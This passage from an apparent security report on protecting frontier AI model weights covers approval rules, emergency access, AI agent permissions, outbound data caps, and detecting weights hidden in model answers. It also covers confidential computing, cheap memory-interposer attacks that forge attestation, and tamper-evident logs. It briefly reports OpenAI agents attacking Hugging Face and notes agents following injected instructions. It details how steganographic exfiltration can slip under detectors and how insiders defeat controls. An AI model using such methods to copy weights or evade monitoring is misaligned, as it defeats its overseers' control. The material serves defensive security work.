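If each custodian has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to abuse their access, a group of five has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one such person and a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least two. Reducing the group from 20 to five therefore cuts the risk by a factor of less than four when people can act alone, but by about 17 when two must agree, because 20 people form 190 possible pairs and five form only ten. The 1 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate, but the comparison holds for any small rate.

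This gives some support to the RAND experts who wanted very few people to have access to the weights. But a small group is hard to staff, because somebody has to be available at night, on holidays and when others are ill. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that at least one custodian from the highest sensitivity level must take part in any operation on the weights. If five such custodians share the work with 15 other approvers, and everyone has the same 1 per cent risk of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls a valid pair is about 0.8 per cent. That is half the risk of letting any two of the 20 approve, but about eight times the risk with five custodians alone.

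The two-person rule also has to apply to the people who run the approval system. An engineer who can edit the policy file alone can remove the requirement for a second person and then approve her own requests. Barrett and colleagues describe this policy as likely to be among the most security-sensitive configuration a company has, so changes to it need two people as well. Thiergart and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which two custodians each hold part of a cryptographic secret and neither part works alone. An administrator who takes over the approval software still can't decrypt the weights. After the two parts are combined, the full key must not remain in one place, because a thief would then need only that copy.

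### When two approvers are not independent

The calculation assumes that compromises are independent of each other. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. He argued that adding guards can reduce security because a single cause can defeat several guards at once, each guard may work less carefully when others are also on watch, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Adding guards also increases the number of potential insiders.

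Custodians do not always fail independently. An intelligence service that has recruited one of them knows that it needs another, and its recruit can tell it which colleague has debts or a grievance. An outsider can deceive several custodians with the same false emergency. Barrett and colleagues identify identical workstations as another common cause of failure, because an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the rest. Approval can also fail without an attacker, because a custodian who has approved 200 genuine requests in a month may barely read the next one.

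The table shows how far such links change the result. All the added probabilities are invented.

| Assumption | 20 custodians | 5 custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Any custodian can act alone | 18% | 5% |
| Two must agree; compromises are independent | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Two must agree; a 2% chance that one attack takes over all their computers | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Two must agree; a lone compromised custodian wins over a colleague in 30% of cases | 6.6% | 1.5% |
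| Two must agree; colleagues approve one bad request in ten without reading it, and the insider tries ten times | 12% | 3.2% |

Careless approval does the most damage, because ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. With 20 custodians, careless approval removes about two-thirds of the benefit of the second approver. Choosing fewer custodians can't protect against a flaw that they all share, so the attack on all computers matters most for the small group, where it raises the risk about twentyfold.

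Barrett and colleagues suggest that engineers confirm risky operations on a separate, locked-down phone, in addition to getting a colleague's approval. The phone helps if an attacker controls the workstations, but not if the engineer is dishonest. To guard against an engineer and an approver being recruited together, an operator can rotate the approvers or let the system choose one at random, so that an insider cannot always ask the same friend.

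Approvers are careless partly because of differences in rank. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager who is standing at his desk, and suggest letting the engineer refer the approval to a security team afterwards. An operator could also measure carelessness by sending occasional test requests that any careful reader would reject. If approvers let one in ten through, the last row of the table is a better guide than the second. Sending approvers fewer requests would also help, because they don't read 200 properly.

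### Emergencies

Access controls can block administrators when they urgently need access. For example, a faulty update might lock out every administrator while a training run is failing. Companies therefore keep a "break-glass" route, named after the fire alarm, that bypasses some or all of the normal checks.

Google requires a second person's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services, except during a lockout, when a single engineer may open a shell. Google keeps the keys for that shell offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service running, testing it regularly and monitoring every use. When the network's own access checks fail, they would allow emergency access only from specially guarded rooms.

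*Zero Touch Prod*, a talk by two Google engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), describes fallbacks for when parts of the approval system fail. If the approval service is down, the engineer contacts the team that runs it or gives a reason and asks to proceed alone, which should alert the security staff. If the proxy is down, the engineer asks for temporary membership of the role itself. An attacker who can disable the proxy may therefore be able to restore the broader access it replaced. The alert has to reach someone outside the affected team quickly.

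Many emergencies in a training cluster do not require access to the model weights. An engineer can usually stop a job, isolate a faulty server or restart from the last checkpoint without being able to read the checkpoint's contents. Separate emergency roles for these actions would let engineers respond to a hardware fault at night without being given read access to the checkpoint store.

Waiting for an approver can also leave machines idle. At $2 per GPU-hour, a ten-minute wait would cost a cluster of 100,000 accelerators about $33,000, as much as a false rack alarm. Ten such waits a month would cost about $330,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the $144 million spent on computing time over 30 days. This is affordable if an approver is always on call. If the only approver is asleep and the wait lasts five hours, a single incident costs $1 million and creates strong pressure to restore standing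 access.

### Departures

Expiring grants reduce the risk when an administrator leaves, but they do not remove it. The person may still be eligible to request access, have a grant that runs until evening or know a password that the whole team shares. The employer has to remove the eligibility, cancel current certificates, close open sessions and replace any shared secrets. It also has to look for scheduled jobs and automated accounts the person created, because these can stay active after the person's own account is gone.

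The order of revoking access and telling the employee matters most in a dismissal. An access grant that expired at the end of the day would have lasted too long to prevent the alleged deletions at Opexus, which took about an hour. Thiergart and colleagues call for suspending access when signs of risk emerge, which may be well before anyone decides on a dismissal. This will sometimes affect innocent people, and a suspension is easier to justify if it is short, covers only the most sensitive systems and leads promptly to a review.

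### Approving code in place of people

A colleague who approves a four-hour administrator session approves everything the administrator might do in that time. The colleague would know much more about what they were allowing if they approved the exact change instead. Under Google's Zero Touch Prod rule, software should make every change to production or check it in advance, except for changes made through an audited emergency route.

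Under this method, an engineer writes a change to the code or configuration and another engineer reviews it. A build system then produces the program from the reviewed source, and the scheduler runs the program only if it can verify where it came from. Google enforces this for most of its production work. In OpenAI's 2024 system, more than one person had to approve changes to infrastructure code. Automated checks also restored the expected configuration, usually several times a day, which would often have undone changes an administrator made by hand.

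The SL5 draft applies the idea most strictly to weight enclaves, where the accelerators themselves must check that code is signed before they run it. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments from the enclaves, so neither a researcher nor an intruder using her stolen login can open a notebook there and run ad hoc code.

Code review and signing have weaknesses. A reviewer can miss a malicious line, especially in a change of several thousand lines. The signing key becomes a target, because whoever controls it can get any program accepted. A signed program that runs any script it receives can also let unreviewed code run, since the signature covers only the program. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that even when all code is reviewed, an engineer acting alone might go back to an old version with a known security flaw. The old version has a valid history, so the system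 also needs a list of versions that it no longer accepts.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a harder problem, in which an attacker combines operations that are each permitted. One approved program might copy data to a buffer and another might send the buffer's contents to a log. Neither program leaks anything alone, but together they could leak part of the weights. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or having developers merge many small operations into larger ones and verify those. The first idea comes from a research design, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either would work for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

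The best-known estimate of this approach's benefits is for accidents. Czapiński and Wolafka classified a sample of Google's outage reports and estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages in scope. They found that the savings far exceeded the cost of adoption. They also calculated how the risk grows as more engineers get access. If each engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, a team of 14 has a 1.4 per cent chance of at least one, and 100 such teams (1,400 engineers) have a 75 per cent chance.

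The 13 per cent figure is an estimate by two engineers who favoured the system. They give neither their sample size nor their criteria for counting outages, and Google's services in 2019 were quite different from a training cluster in 2026. The estimate also does not measure how many malicious insiders the method would stop. But mistyped commands stop training runs far more often than administrators take bribes, so the estimate gives developers an ordinary business reason to adopt a security control, and that may matter more than the exact percentage.

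### Automated accounts and AI agents

Replacing administrators with automation moves their privileges to programs. A typical example is a fault-finding tool that starts and stops training jobs automatically. If it runs under an administrator's account, anyone who takes it over can do everything the administrator can, and the log records their actions under the administrator's name.

Such a program needs its own identity and a short list of permitted actions. The restart tool must stop a job, choose healthy servers and start the job again. It doesn't need to read the checkpoint, because the training job can load that under a separate identity. Czapiński and Wolafka add two limits that suit automation well. A rate limit stops a program from changing too much at once, and an independent safety check can block an action that would be harmful at that moment, such as rebooting a large part of the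 fleet. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that one system sign configuration files and another distribute them, so that an attacker who controls the distributor can't send out their own files.

A program proves its identity with a token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. A token that expires after an hour is of little use to a thief who finds it in a log the next day. A long training job has to renew its token many times, and each renewal can include a check that the run is still approved. The renewal service has to be very reliable, because the job depends on it to keep running.

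AI agents need the same treatment for an additional reason. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent decides what to do as it runs, and it may follow instructions hidden in a web page or file. Many coding tools run under the login of the person who started them. If that person can read the weights, so can the agent, even if its task is only to edit a plotting script. An agent should have its own identity and only the rights its task needs. For example, its token might let it submit jobs of up to eight accelerators to one project's queue for six hours, but not access the checkpoint store or create more tokens.

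*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report the privilege level at which their models can run commands, how much model-written code goes into production without human review, and whether the models can raise their own access. The last point is easy to get wrong because an agent that cannot change its own permissions may still be able to edit the file that sets them, or start a second agent under an account with more access.

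People cannot approve every step an agent takes. OpenAI's July test involved 1,200 agents. If each made five requests an hour and each request took a minute to read, 100 reviewers would have to work without a break. Access policies therefore have to decide nearly all requests automatically, so that people can concentrate on a few dangerous ones, such as requests for access to weights, the internet or the permissions themselves.

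A model's approval shouldn't count as one of the two required approvals. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems and may be fooled by the same trick, so using a model as the second approver recreates the problem of identical workstations in a worse form. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to fool models that review code. A model can still usefully add objections to a human reviewer's list.

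OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened these permissions after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then allowed code to run under tighter restrictions and reviewed the remaining workloads individually. Model-written code must now run in a more strongly isolated environment, and OpenAI designed the network so that compromising one workload should not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

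OpenAI also reported reducing standing privileges. Two years earlier, in 2024, it had described least-privilege roles and expiring grants for sensitive resources in the same research infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible, because the 2024 system applied its strictest rules only to sensitive resources and allowed exceptions for research. But the later account shows that a company with a good access tool can still accumulate privileges that it wants to remove after an incident.

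### The cost to research

Researchers object that such rules suit a web service, which changes in planned steps, better than research, where each step depends on the result of the last. The problem is clearest in debugging. When a training run goes wrong on one server out of thousands, an engineer often wants to pause the program, inspect its memory and try a change immediately. If each attempt needs review and a signature, she loses time and her train of thought.

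Interpretability research suffers even more, because it consists largely of small, improvised questions about what happens inside a model. Suppose a researcher runs 20 short experiments a day, each suggested by the one before. If every new piece of code takes two hours to test and sign, she can run at most four in an eight-hour day. Her work may also uncover a hidden behaviour that a saboteur has planted, so slowing it down can weaken security too.

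The companies' accounts support part of this objection. Google concedes that its code-verification rule may slow early development and experiments that use no sensitive data, and that some work will always have to be exempt. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions were sometimes vital to research, but that other safeguards had to make up for them. In August 2026 it reported that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many workloads were still on hold until it could move them to the new environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI gave no figure for the delay, and much of it came from rebuilding a running research system in a hurry. A laboratory that designed its cluster this way from the start would probably lose less time.

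Thiergart and colleagues respond by keeping the strictly controlled area small. The weight enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no outside connection but much looser internal rules. In this outer network, researchers can write and test new code without the full human review, and AI agents can run experiments in confined machines with limited privileges. Only code that needs access to the protected weights goes through testing and signing. A researcher could develop a new training method on a small model in the outer network, changing it 50 times in an afternoon, and submit only the final version to the enclave.

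Google similarly divides its work into four classes by sensitivity. It keeps the most critical work on dedicated machines and runs unverified code only on development machines. Separate pools waste some capacity, because idle machines in one pool cannot easily be used for another pool's work. Google considers the waste negligible for its most critical services, which need relatively few machines. A frontier developer can't assume the waste will be negligible, because training is the main use of its cluster and needs direct access to the weights, so the strict area may contain most of the accelerators.

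The arrangement works well for anyone who can do most of their work on a less sensitive model. It helps much less with debugging a fault that appears only at full scale, and it helps interpretability research least, because Thiergart and colleagues place that research inside the enclave, where interactive coding is banned. A set of signed research tools that accept limited instructions could soften the ban. A researcher could choose a layer of the model, supply some prompts and receive a summary of the activity there, without submitting new code each time. Google did much the same for engineers who had used a shell for a few routine commands. The tools would cover only established methods, so a new method would still have to wait for review.

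A developer can also make the rules stricter where more is at stake. Barrett and colleagues advise against protecting everything equally, and argue that broad access to source code helps engineers learn, fix bugs outside their own area and notice bad code. Expiring access and separate identities for agents cause researchers little inconvenience and make sense across the whole cluster. Two-person approval is worth the delays for reading, copying or changing weights, but hardly worth them for restarting a failed job. The ban on interactive work is the most burdensome rule, and the case for it is strongest for a model whose theft would do serious harm.

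## Limits on copying weights out, and laboratory attacks on protected hardware

Approval rules and expiring access grants work only while the software that enforces them is sound, and some administrator always runs that software. Developers therefore also want controls that still work if someone with full rights on the servers turns hostile. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights, and encryption inside the chips is meant to ensure that anything the administrator steals is unreadable.

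### How long a copy takes

An outbound limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Suppose the weights take up *S* bytes, the thief can compress them by a factor of *c*, and the cap is *B* bytes per second. Copying them out then takes at least

*T* = *S* / (*cB*).

With 2 TB of weights and a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the copying time *T* is two million seconds, or 23 days. Fourfold compression cuts this to under six days. Both figures assume the thief fills the whole link throughout, which anyone watching the traffic should notice. If he uses only a tenth of the link to stay hidden, the compressed copy takes 58 days.

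A developer can turn the formula round to choose the cap. For a compressed copy to take a year, the cap has to be

2 TB / (4 × 365 days) ≈ 16 kilobytes per second.

At about two bytes per token, this cap still lets out some 8,000 tokens of text a second, or 685 million a day. A company with 1,000 researchers could send each of them far more than they could read. But if 1,200 AI agents, the number in OpenAI's July test, each sent 50 tokens a second to machines outside the protected network, together they would send more than seven times what the cap allows.

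The cap has to be set in equipment that the servers' administrators cannot reconfigure. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if nobody detects an attempt to copy the weights. Anthropic says it limits outbound traffic to protect its weights. Such a limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, or from taking small files like those Ding took from Google.

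### How small a thief can make a model

*c* is the least certain number in the formula. Companies often shrink models to a half or a quarter of their original size by storing each weight in fewer bits. They need the smaller model to run fast as it is, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this freedom helps. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they describe as 16-fold compression, although those figures give about 14-fold. They then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A standard method that compressed the model to the same size reduced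 its score to about the level of random guessing.

A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse. Its score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, and at three bits the new method did no better than the standard one. But Brown and colleagues used only 50 million tokens to repair this model, a twentieth as many as for the smaller one, so it may have needed more training. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. They base this estimate on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not test what the compressed model could still do.

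None of these models is close to frontier size, so the results don't show what compression factor *c* a thief would achieve on a frontier model. A cautious developer should still plan for more than fourfold compression. At 16-fold compression, the 1-megabyte cap would hold for about 35 hours instead of 23 days, and a cap meant to last a year would have to fall to 4 kilobytes per second.

Making the weights themselves harder to steal has helped less. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this raised its compressed size by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also studied a scheme that rearranges the weights at intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer with little effort, though rebuilding a whole model looked much harder. A hidden watermark worked better, taking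 a tenth of a second to compute and surviving a short period of further training. If every copy carries a different mark, investigators could tell which server a leaked model came from and whose access to check, though the mark does not slow the theft itself. The researchers did not test the mark against someone trying to remove it.

### When the service itself sends out terabytes

An outbound limit suits internal use much better than a popular product. A service that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at about two bytes each, emits

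1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 TB

a day. The cap has to let this traffic through, so it also allows enough data out each day for a full copy of the weights. With fourfold compression, six hours' worth would do.

A thief would have to hide the weights inside answers that look normal, a technique called steganography, because customers would complain if stolen data replaced every answer. The thief would then collect those answers through accounts under their control. Brown and colleagues model such a theft for a system with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assume that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, receives ten pages of text a day through each, and can use a tenth of the bits for hidden data. Copying out the uncompressed weights would then take 6,000 days. If the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a one in 400 chance of finishing undetected. With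 32-fold compression, the theft takes 188 days and the chance of success rises to 83 per cent.

These odds assume thirty-two-fold compression, which is more than the researchers showed to be nearly harmless, and a daily chance of detection that stays constant however much data the thief moves. The effect of images is more robust. One image per account per day shortens the uncompressed theft from 6,000 days to about 118, because an image file is some 50 times larger than an account's daily text. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the language model's servers from those that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the most valuable weights.

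### Looking for weights hidden in answers

If a developer cannot tightly cap the volume of outgoing data, it can check the model's answers for hidden data. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers that the computer derives from a starting value called the seed. If a second computer runs the same model on the same prompt with the same seed, nearly every token should match. To hide data in an answer, a compromised server has to choose some tokens that differ from the ones the second computer produces.

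Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built a checking system on this idea in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The company logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server rechecks a random sample. Checking takes less computation than generating, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. Even uncompromised servers can produce different results, because accelerators add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. At about 2 per cent of positions, this could change which token is chosen. The checker therefore estimates how likely an uncompromised server was to produce each token and flags the improbable ones.

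Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, with a 30-billion-parameter model, a thief trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for hidden data. That slows the theft at least 200-fold, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the body of the paper. A company checking a trillion tokens a day would get up to 10 billion false flags daily at the first rate and 100 million at the second. Checking only a sample would reduce both numbers, but the company would still have to decide how many flags justify an investigation.

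In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (October 2026) address that decision by adding up weak evidence over many answers and raising an alarm only when the total becomes hard to explain by rounding. Their method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long it runs, provided that the prompts, model and servers stay like those used to calibrate it. They tested it on four models, against a simpler attacker who does not know the seed and a stronger one who knows it and changes a token only where two candidates are almost tied, so that each change looks like a rounding error.

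The new detector caught the simpler attack in all 1,000 simulated streams per model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no alarms on honest traffic. The 2025 classifier, set to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, missed this attack completely and raised alarms on all the honest streams. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both the new paper and the earlier one it criticises. The criticism applies to one way of using the classifier's scores, since the earlier paper left open how to combine them, and it does not disprove the 2025 calculation of how much could leak.

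The stronger attacker did better. On one model, the detector caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every stream, usually after about 85 answers. On another, it caught nothing in 250 answers even at 0.030 bits. For a service producing a trillion tokens a day, that second rate comes to

0.0304 × 10¹² ÷ 8 ≈ 3.8 gigabytes

a day. Stealing 2 TB would take about 530 days, or 130 with fourfold compression. Watching for longer, or calibrating on more than the 125 honest answers used for each model, might catch the leak sooner. Small secrets are another matter. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, which would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

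Both papers assume that the checking server is honest. Rinberg and colleagues also assume tamper-evident logs, a secret choice of which answers to check, and an attacker with no physical access and no side channel, such as a message hidden in the timing of the answers. An administrator who controls the main servers, the logs and the checker could defeat the scheme, so the developer has to divide control of them among different people.

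### The network rules of a weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues instead keep customers off the network altogether. Each of their weight enclaves occupies a single physical facility. A developer may run several enclaves, but no network may link them directly. A hardware cap limits what leaves each enclave, and anything larger must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives, with physical safeguards. Enclave traffic that leaves the hardened rooms must run through protected conduit, even if it is encrypted.

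The cap protects the weights only if they are much larger than the data that has to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues require other controls when they are not. To save capacity, they suggest that a developer move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, remove a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves, or send out summaries instead of full results. The protected model could also write only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. This would help with the 1,200 agents, whose working notes would otherwise use most of the link's capacity.

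Training spread over several sites conflicts with these rules. Usually, each site trains on different data, and after every step the sites combine their proposed corrections to the weights, called gradients. Each weight has one correction, so an uncompressed set of gradients is about as large as the model. A link that can carry gradients every few seconds can therefore carry the weights in the same time. Under a cap of 16 kilobytes per second, a single exchange for a trillion-parameter model would take four years.

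*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using slow external links to check compliance with a treaty. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow one to the outside can run a model to answer questions but cannot usefully join a larger training run. The slow link is also an obstacle for a developer that wants to train across sites.

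The sites could instead work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media, an option Thiergart and colleagues call speculative. This might suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A courier can easily carry 2 TB, but a run that normally combines its updates every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times less often and might learn much worse as a result. An insider could also be the courier, so whoever carries the drives should not have the decryption key.

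The alternative is to permit a fast link protected by two encryption devices from different manufacturers. The draft already requires such pairs for ordinary links between facilities, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this can withstand attack by a state over long distances. Even perfect encryption would protect the data only in transit. The link would still give an insider at either end a fast way to copy weights to the other site, so the outbound cap would no longer contain a theft within one building.

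### Confidential computing, step by step

Outbound limits are meant to stop a thief who already has readable weights from copying them out. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the thief from getting readable weights at all, by keeping them encrypted in storage and giving the key only to particular chips running approved software.

The protection starts with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip at the factory. Nobody is supposed to be able to read this key, but the chip can sign messages with it to prove its identity. When the machine starts, the chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it records a digital fingerprint of what it loads.

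The next step, before any weights arrive, is attestation. The developer's key server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number, the chip's identity and the fingerprints of its software. The fresh number stops an attacker from replaying an old statement. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open.

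The accelerator then closes its memory to the host (the server's main processor and operating system, which administrators control) before decrypting the weights. It must encrypt its results before letting the host read them. A large model spans many accelerators, so the links between them also need encryption. An administrator who copies the storage or the host's memory gets only encrypted data.

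An insider who can add her own program to the approved list can still get the key. The chips will correctly report that they are running her program, and the key server will release the key. Changes to the list therefore need two-person approval, like changes to any other access policy. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, and an approved program with a flaw can still leak the weights.

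### What NVIDIA's chips cover

NVIDIA builds confidential computing into its accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues assess the Blackwell generation of these accelerators, which can block the host from accessing their memory and check the code they run. Both functions depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD, so a break in that processor's protection can undo the accelerator's. The manufacturers do not promise to stop physical attacks.

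The SL5 draft sets a higher standard. The accelerator itself would control which memory the host can read, and no host administrator could override it. It would keep its keys in a separate secure component and detect tampering around the computing cores and memory, where the weights must be unencrypted while the chip works on them. If it detected an intrusion, it might erase them. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require a trusted main processor, but new features of this kind take years to reach commercial chips.

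The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth among their ten most important tasks, which also included confidential computing. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A year later, university researchers showed that an attacker who can open the server needs far fewer resources than a state has.

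### Three attacks with cheap equipment

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor protections that encrypt the data in a server's memory modules. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that place a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and the main board.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What broke | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Protected memory under Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: outside the scope of its protection; partial help from a mode on newer processors |
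| WireTap | At most about $1,000 | Interposer that only listens | Intel SGX, including attestation keys | Intel: outside the scope |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Interposer on DDR5 memory, plus control of the operating system | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys under AMD SEV-SNP; the NVIDIA attestation check | Intel and AMD: outside the scope |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham led the work on Battering RAM. Their device behaves normally until someone flips a switch. It then silently redirects protected addresses, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). The same group had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Keysight, which sells testing equipment, puts the cost of these two attacks at $50 to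 $1,000 in *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025).

The third attack matters most for AI. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked DDR5, a newer type of server memory, using second-hand parts. Earlier researchers had estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, so installing every security update would not have stopped them. With those keys, they could sign false statements for any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running AI software without protection.

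The cause is that the processors are designed to encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an eavesdropper can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older consumer chips had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version uses weaker encryption so that it can protect a terabyte.

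The manufacturers do not regard the attacks as flaws to repair. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that this type of memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and that the company will not issue a CVE, the standard public number for a security flaw. It recommends an integrity mode on newer processors, which helps against tampering attacks such as Battering RAM. TEE.fail reads memory traffic without altering it, and it worked on fifth-generation Xeon processors, one of the families that offer the mode. Intel also told the TEE.fail team that updating the processor's internal code could not change the memory encryption. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans any mitigation.

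Intel had disclosed this exclusion in 2021. But customers buy confidential computing partly to avoid trusting whoever runs the building, and the exclusion removes much of its value for that purpose.

Chuang and colleagues broke the evidence a key server uses to decide whether a machine is genuine. They do not report reading the weights from an accelerator's own memory. An insider who extracts an attestation key from one server could use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine. If the key server accepts the false attestation, it sends the insider the key to the weights, and he can decrypt any copy he obtains. A single successful visit to a rack could therefore expose weights that were never on the server he attacked.

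### How much still depends on guarding the rack

Confidential computing remains valuable against someone who works only through a login, as most of the insiders in the known cases did. None of the three attacks worked over the network alone, so a stolen password or a bribed remote administrator would not be enough. Defeating the protection requires someone who can open a server, and a developer can keep the number of people with that access much smaller than the number with administrator accounts.

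RAND's experts gave criminals and insiders at most a 20 per cent chance of breaking hardware's physical protection. That estimate now seems too low for server processors with removable memory, since the equipment for the published attacks costs less than a laptop. Skill is still a barrier. The researchers say hobbyists could carry out these attacks, but the researchers are specialists themselves. Someone repeating their work in a guarded hall would also have much less time.

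A technician could fit an interposer while replacing a faulty memory module, and an escort might not recognise it. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, so the operator should not give administrator rights on servers to anyone who opens them. A technician would then have to conspire with an administrator to carry out the attack. A second technician could also inspect the new module before the case is closed.

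The key server can also check that a request comes from a listed machine. Chuang and colleagues describe a list of individual processors known to be in secure places, and Intel similarly says that owners can identify their machines by certificate. Such a list is easier to keep for a training cluster than for a public service, because the developer knows every server it owns. With this check, the key server would reject a false statement signed with a key from an unlisted machine. A key stolen from a listed server would still work, so the encryption also depends on the rack alarm and the entry log. If they show that someone opened a server without a work order, the operator should suspend it and replace its keys before using it again.

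Future accelerators that control their own memory and erase it when someone tampers with them could reduce this dependence on physical security. Until a developer has tested such chips, it should trust an attestation only if the rack is locked and a second person is present for any work on it. A company with its own guarded hall can meet those conditions, but one that rents space from a colocation operator would most want protection from the operator's technicians, which the processors broken in these attacks do not provide.

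## Experiments in detecting misuse from access logs

When someone fits an interposer to a server, a rack opens, the machine restarts and the key server receives a new request. An operator can connect these events only if it has recorded them, nobody has altered the records and someone spots the pattern among millions of harmless entries. Spotting the pattern is the hardest part, and most published experiments on it use data from a fictional company.

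### What a cluster can log

| Log | What an entry records | A mismatch worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Doors and racks | Badge, door, time | A rack opens without a work order |
| Logins | Account, device, network address | An account logs in from abroad while its owner's badge is in the building |
| File access | Account or job, file, amount read or written | A program reads a checkpoint that no running job needs |
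| Job submissions | Submitter, code version, number of accelerators | A job runs code that nobody has reviewed |
| Approvals | Requester, approver, reason, expiry | Access starts before the approval |
| Network flows | Source, destination, volume | A storage server contacts an unknown address |

A single log rarely proves misuse, since most odd badge scans and large file reads have an innocent explanation. Investigators learn more by joining logs, but this requires accurate clocks and shared identifiers. For example, when a training job reads a checkpoint, the storage system may record only the name of a shared service account. Unless the scheduler passes the job number to the storage system, investigators can't tell who submitted the job.

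### Making the log hard to alter

The usual protection against an administrator who edits the log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes completely if the data change. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*hₙ* = hash(*hₙ₋₁*, entry *n*).

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator who controls the logging machine can hide the change by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onward. Others can then detect it only if they already have a later hash from the original chain. The machine should therefore send its newest hash, and preferably a full copy of each entry, to a store that accepts new records but refuses changes, and different people must run that store. The full copies matter because a hash can reveal that an entry is missing but cannot restore it.

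Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the logging server may be untrustworthy and that outside auditors regularly challenge it to prove that old entries are unchanged. With a simple hash chain, proving that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. They instead arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers two below it, so that about 27 levels connect any entry to the top and the proof shrinks to 3 kilobytes. Small proofs make frequent checks practical, and the scheme depends on these checks because whoever controls the server can safely change any entry they know nobody will check. At least one auditor must also be honest, so a cluster's auditor should not belong to the team that administers the cluster.

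The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. If Lablup's cluster read its 230 gigabytes per second in one-megabyte blocks, it would generate 230,000 events per second. A log that recorded only each file opened and the total amount read would be much smaller and would still show who had read a checkpoint.

A tamper-evident log can still contain false information, such as the entries created when a colleague scanned Ding's badge. An insider might also switch off logging before acting, so a server that unexpectedly stops sending logs should trigger an alert.

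### From a log to an alert

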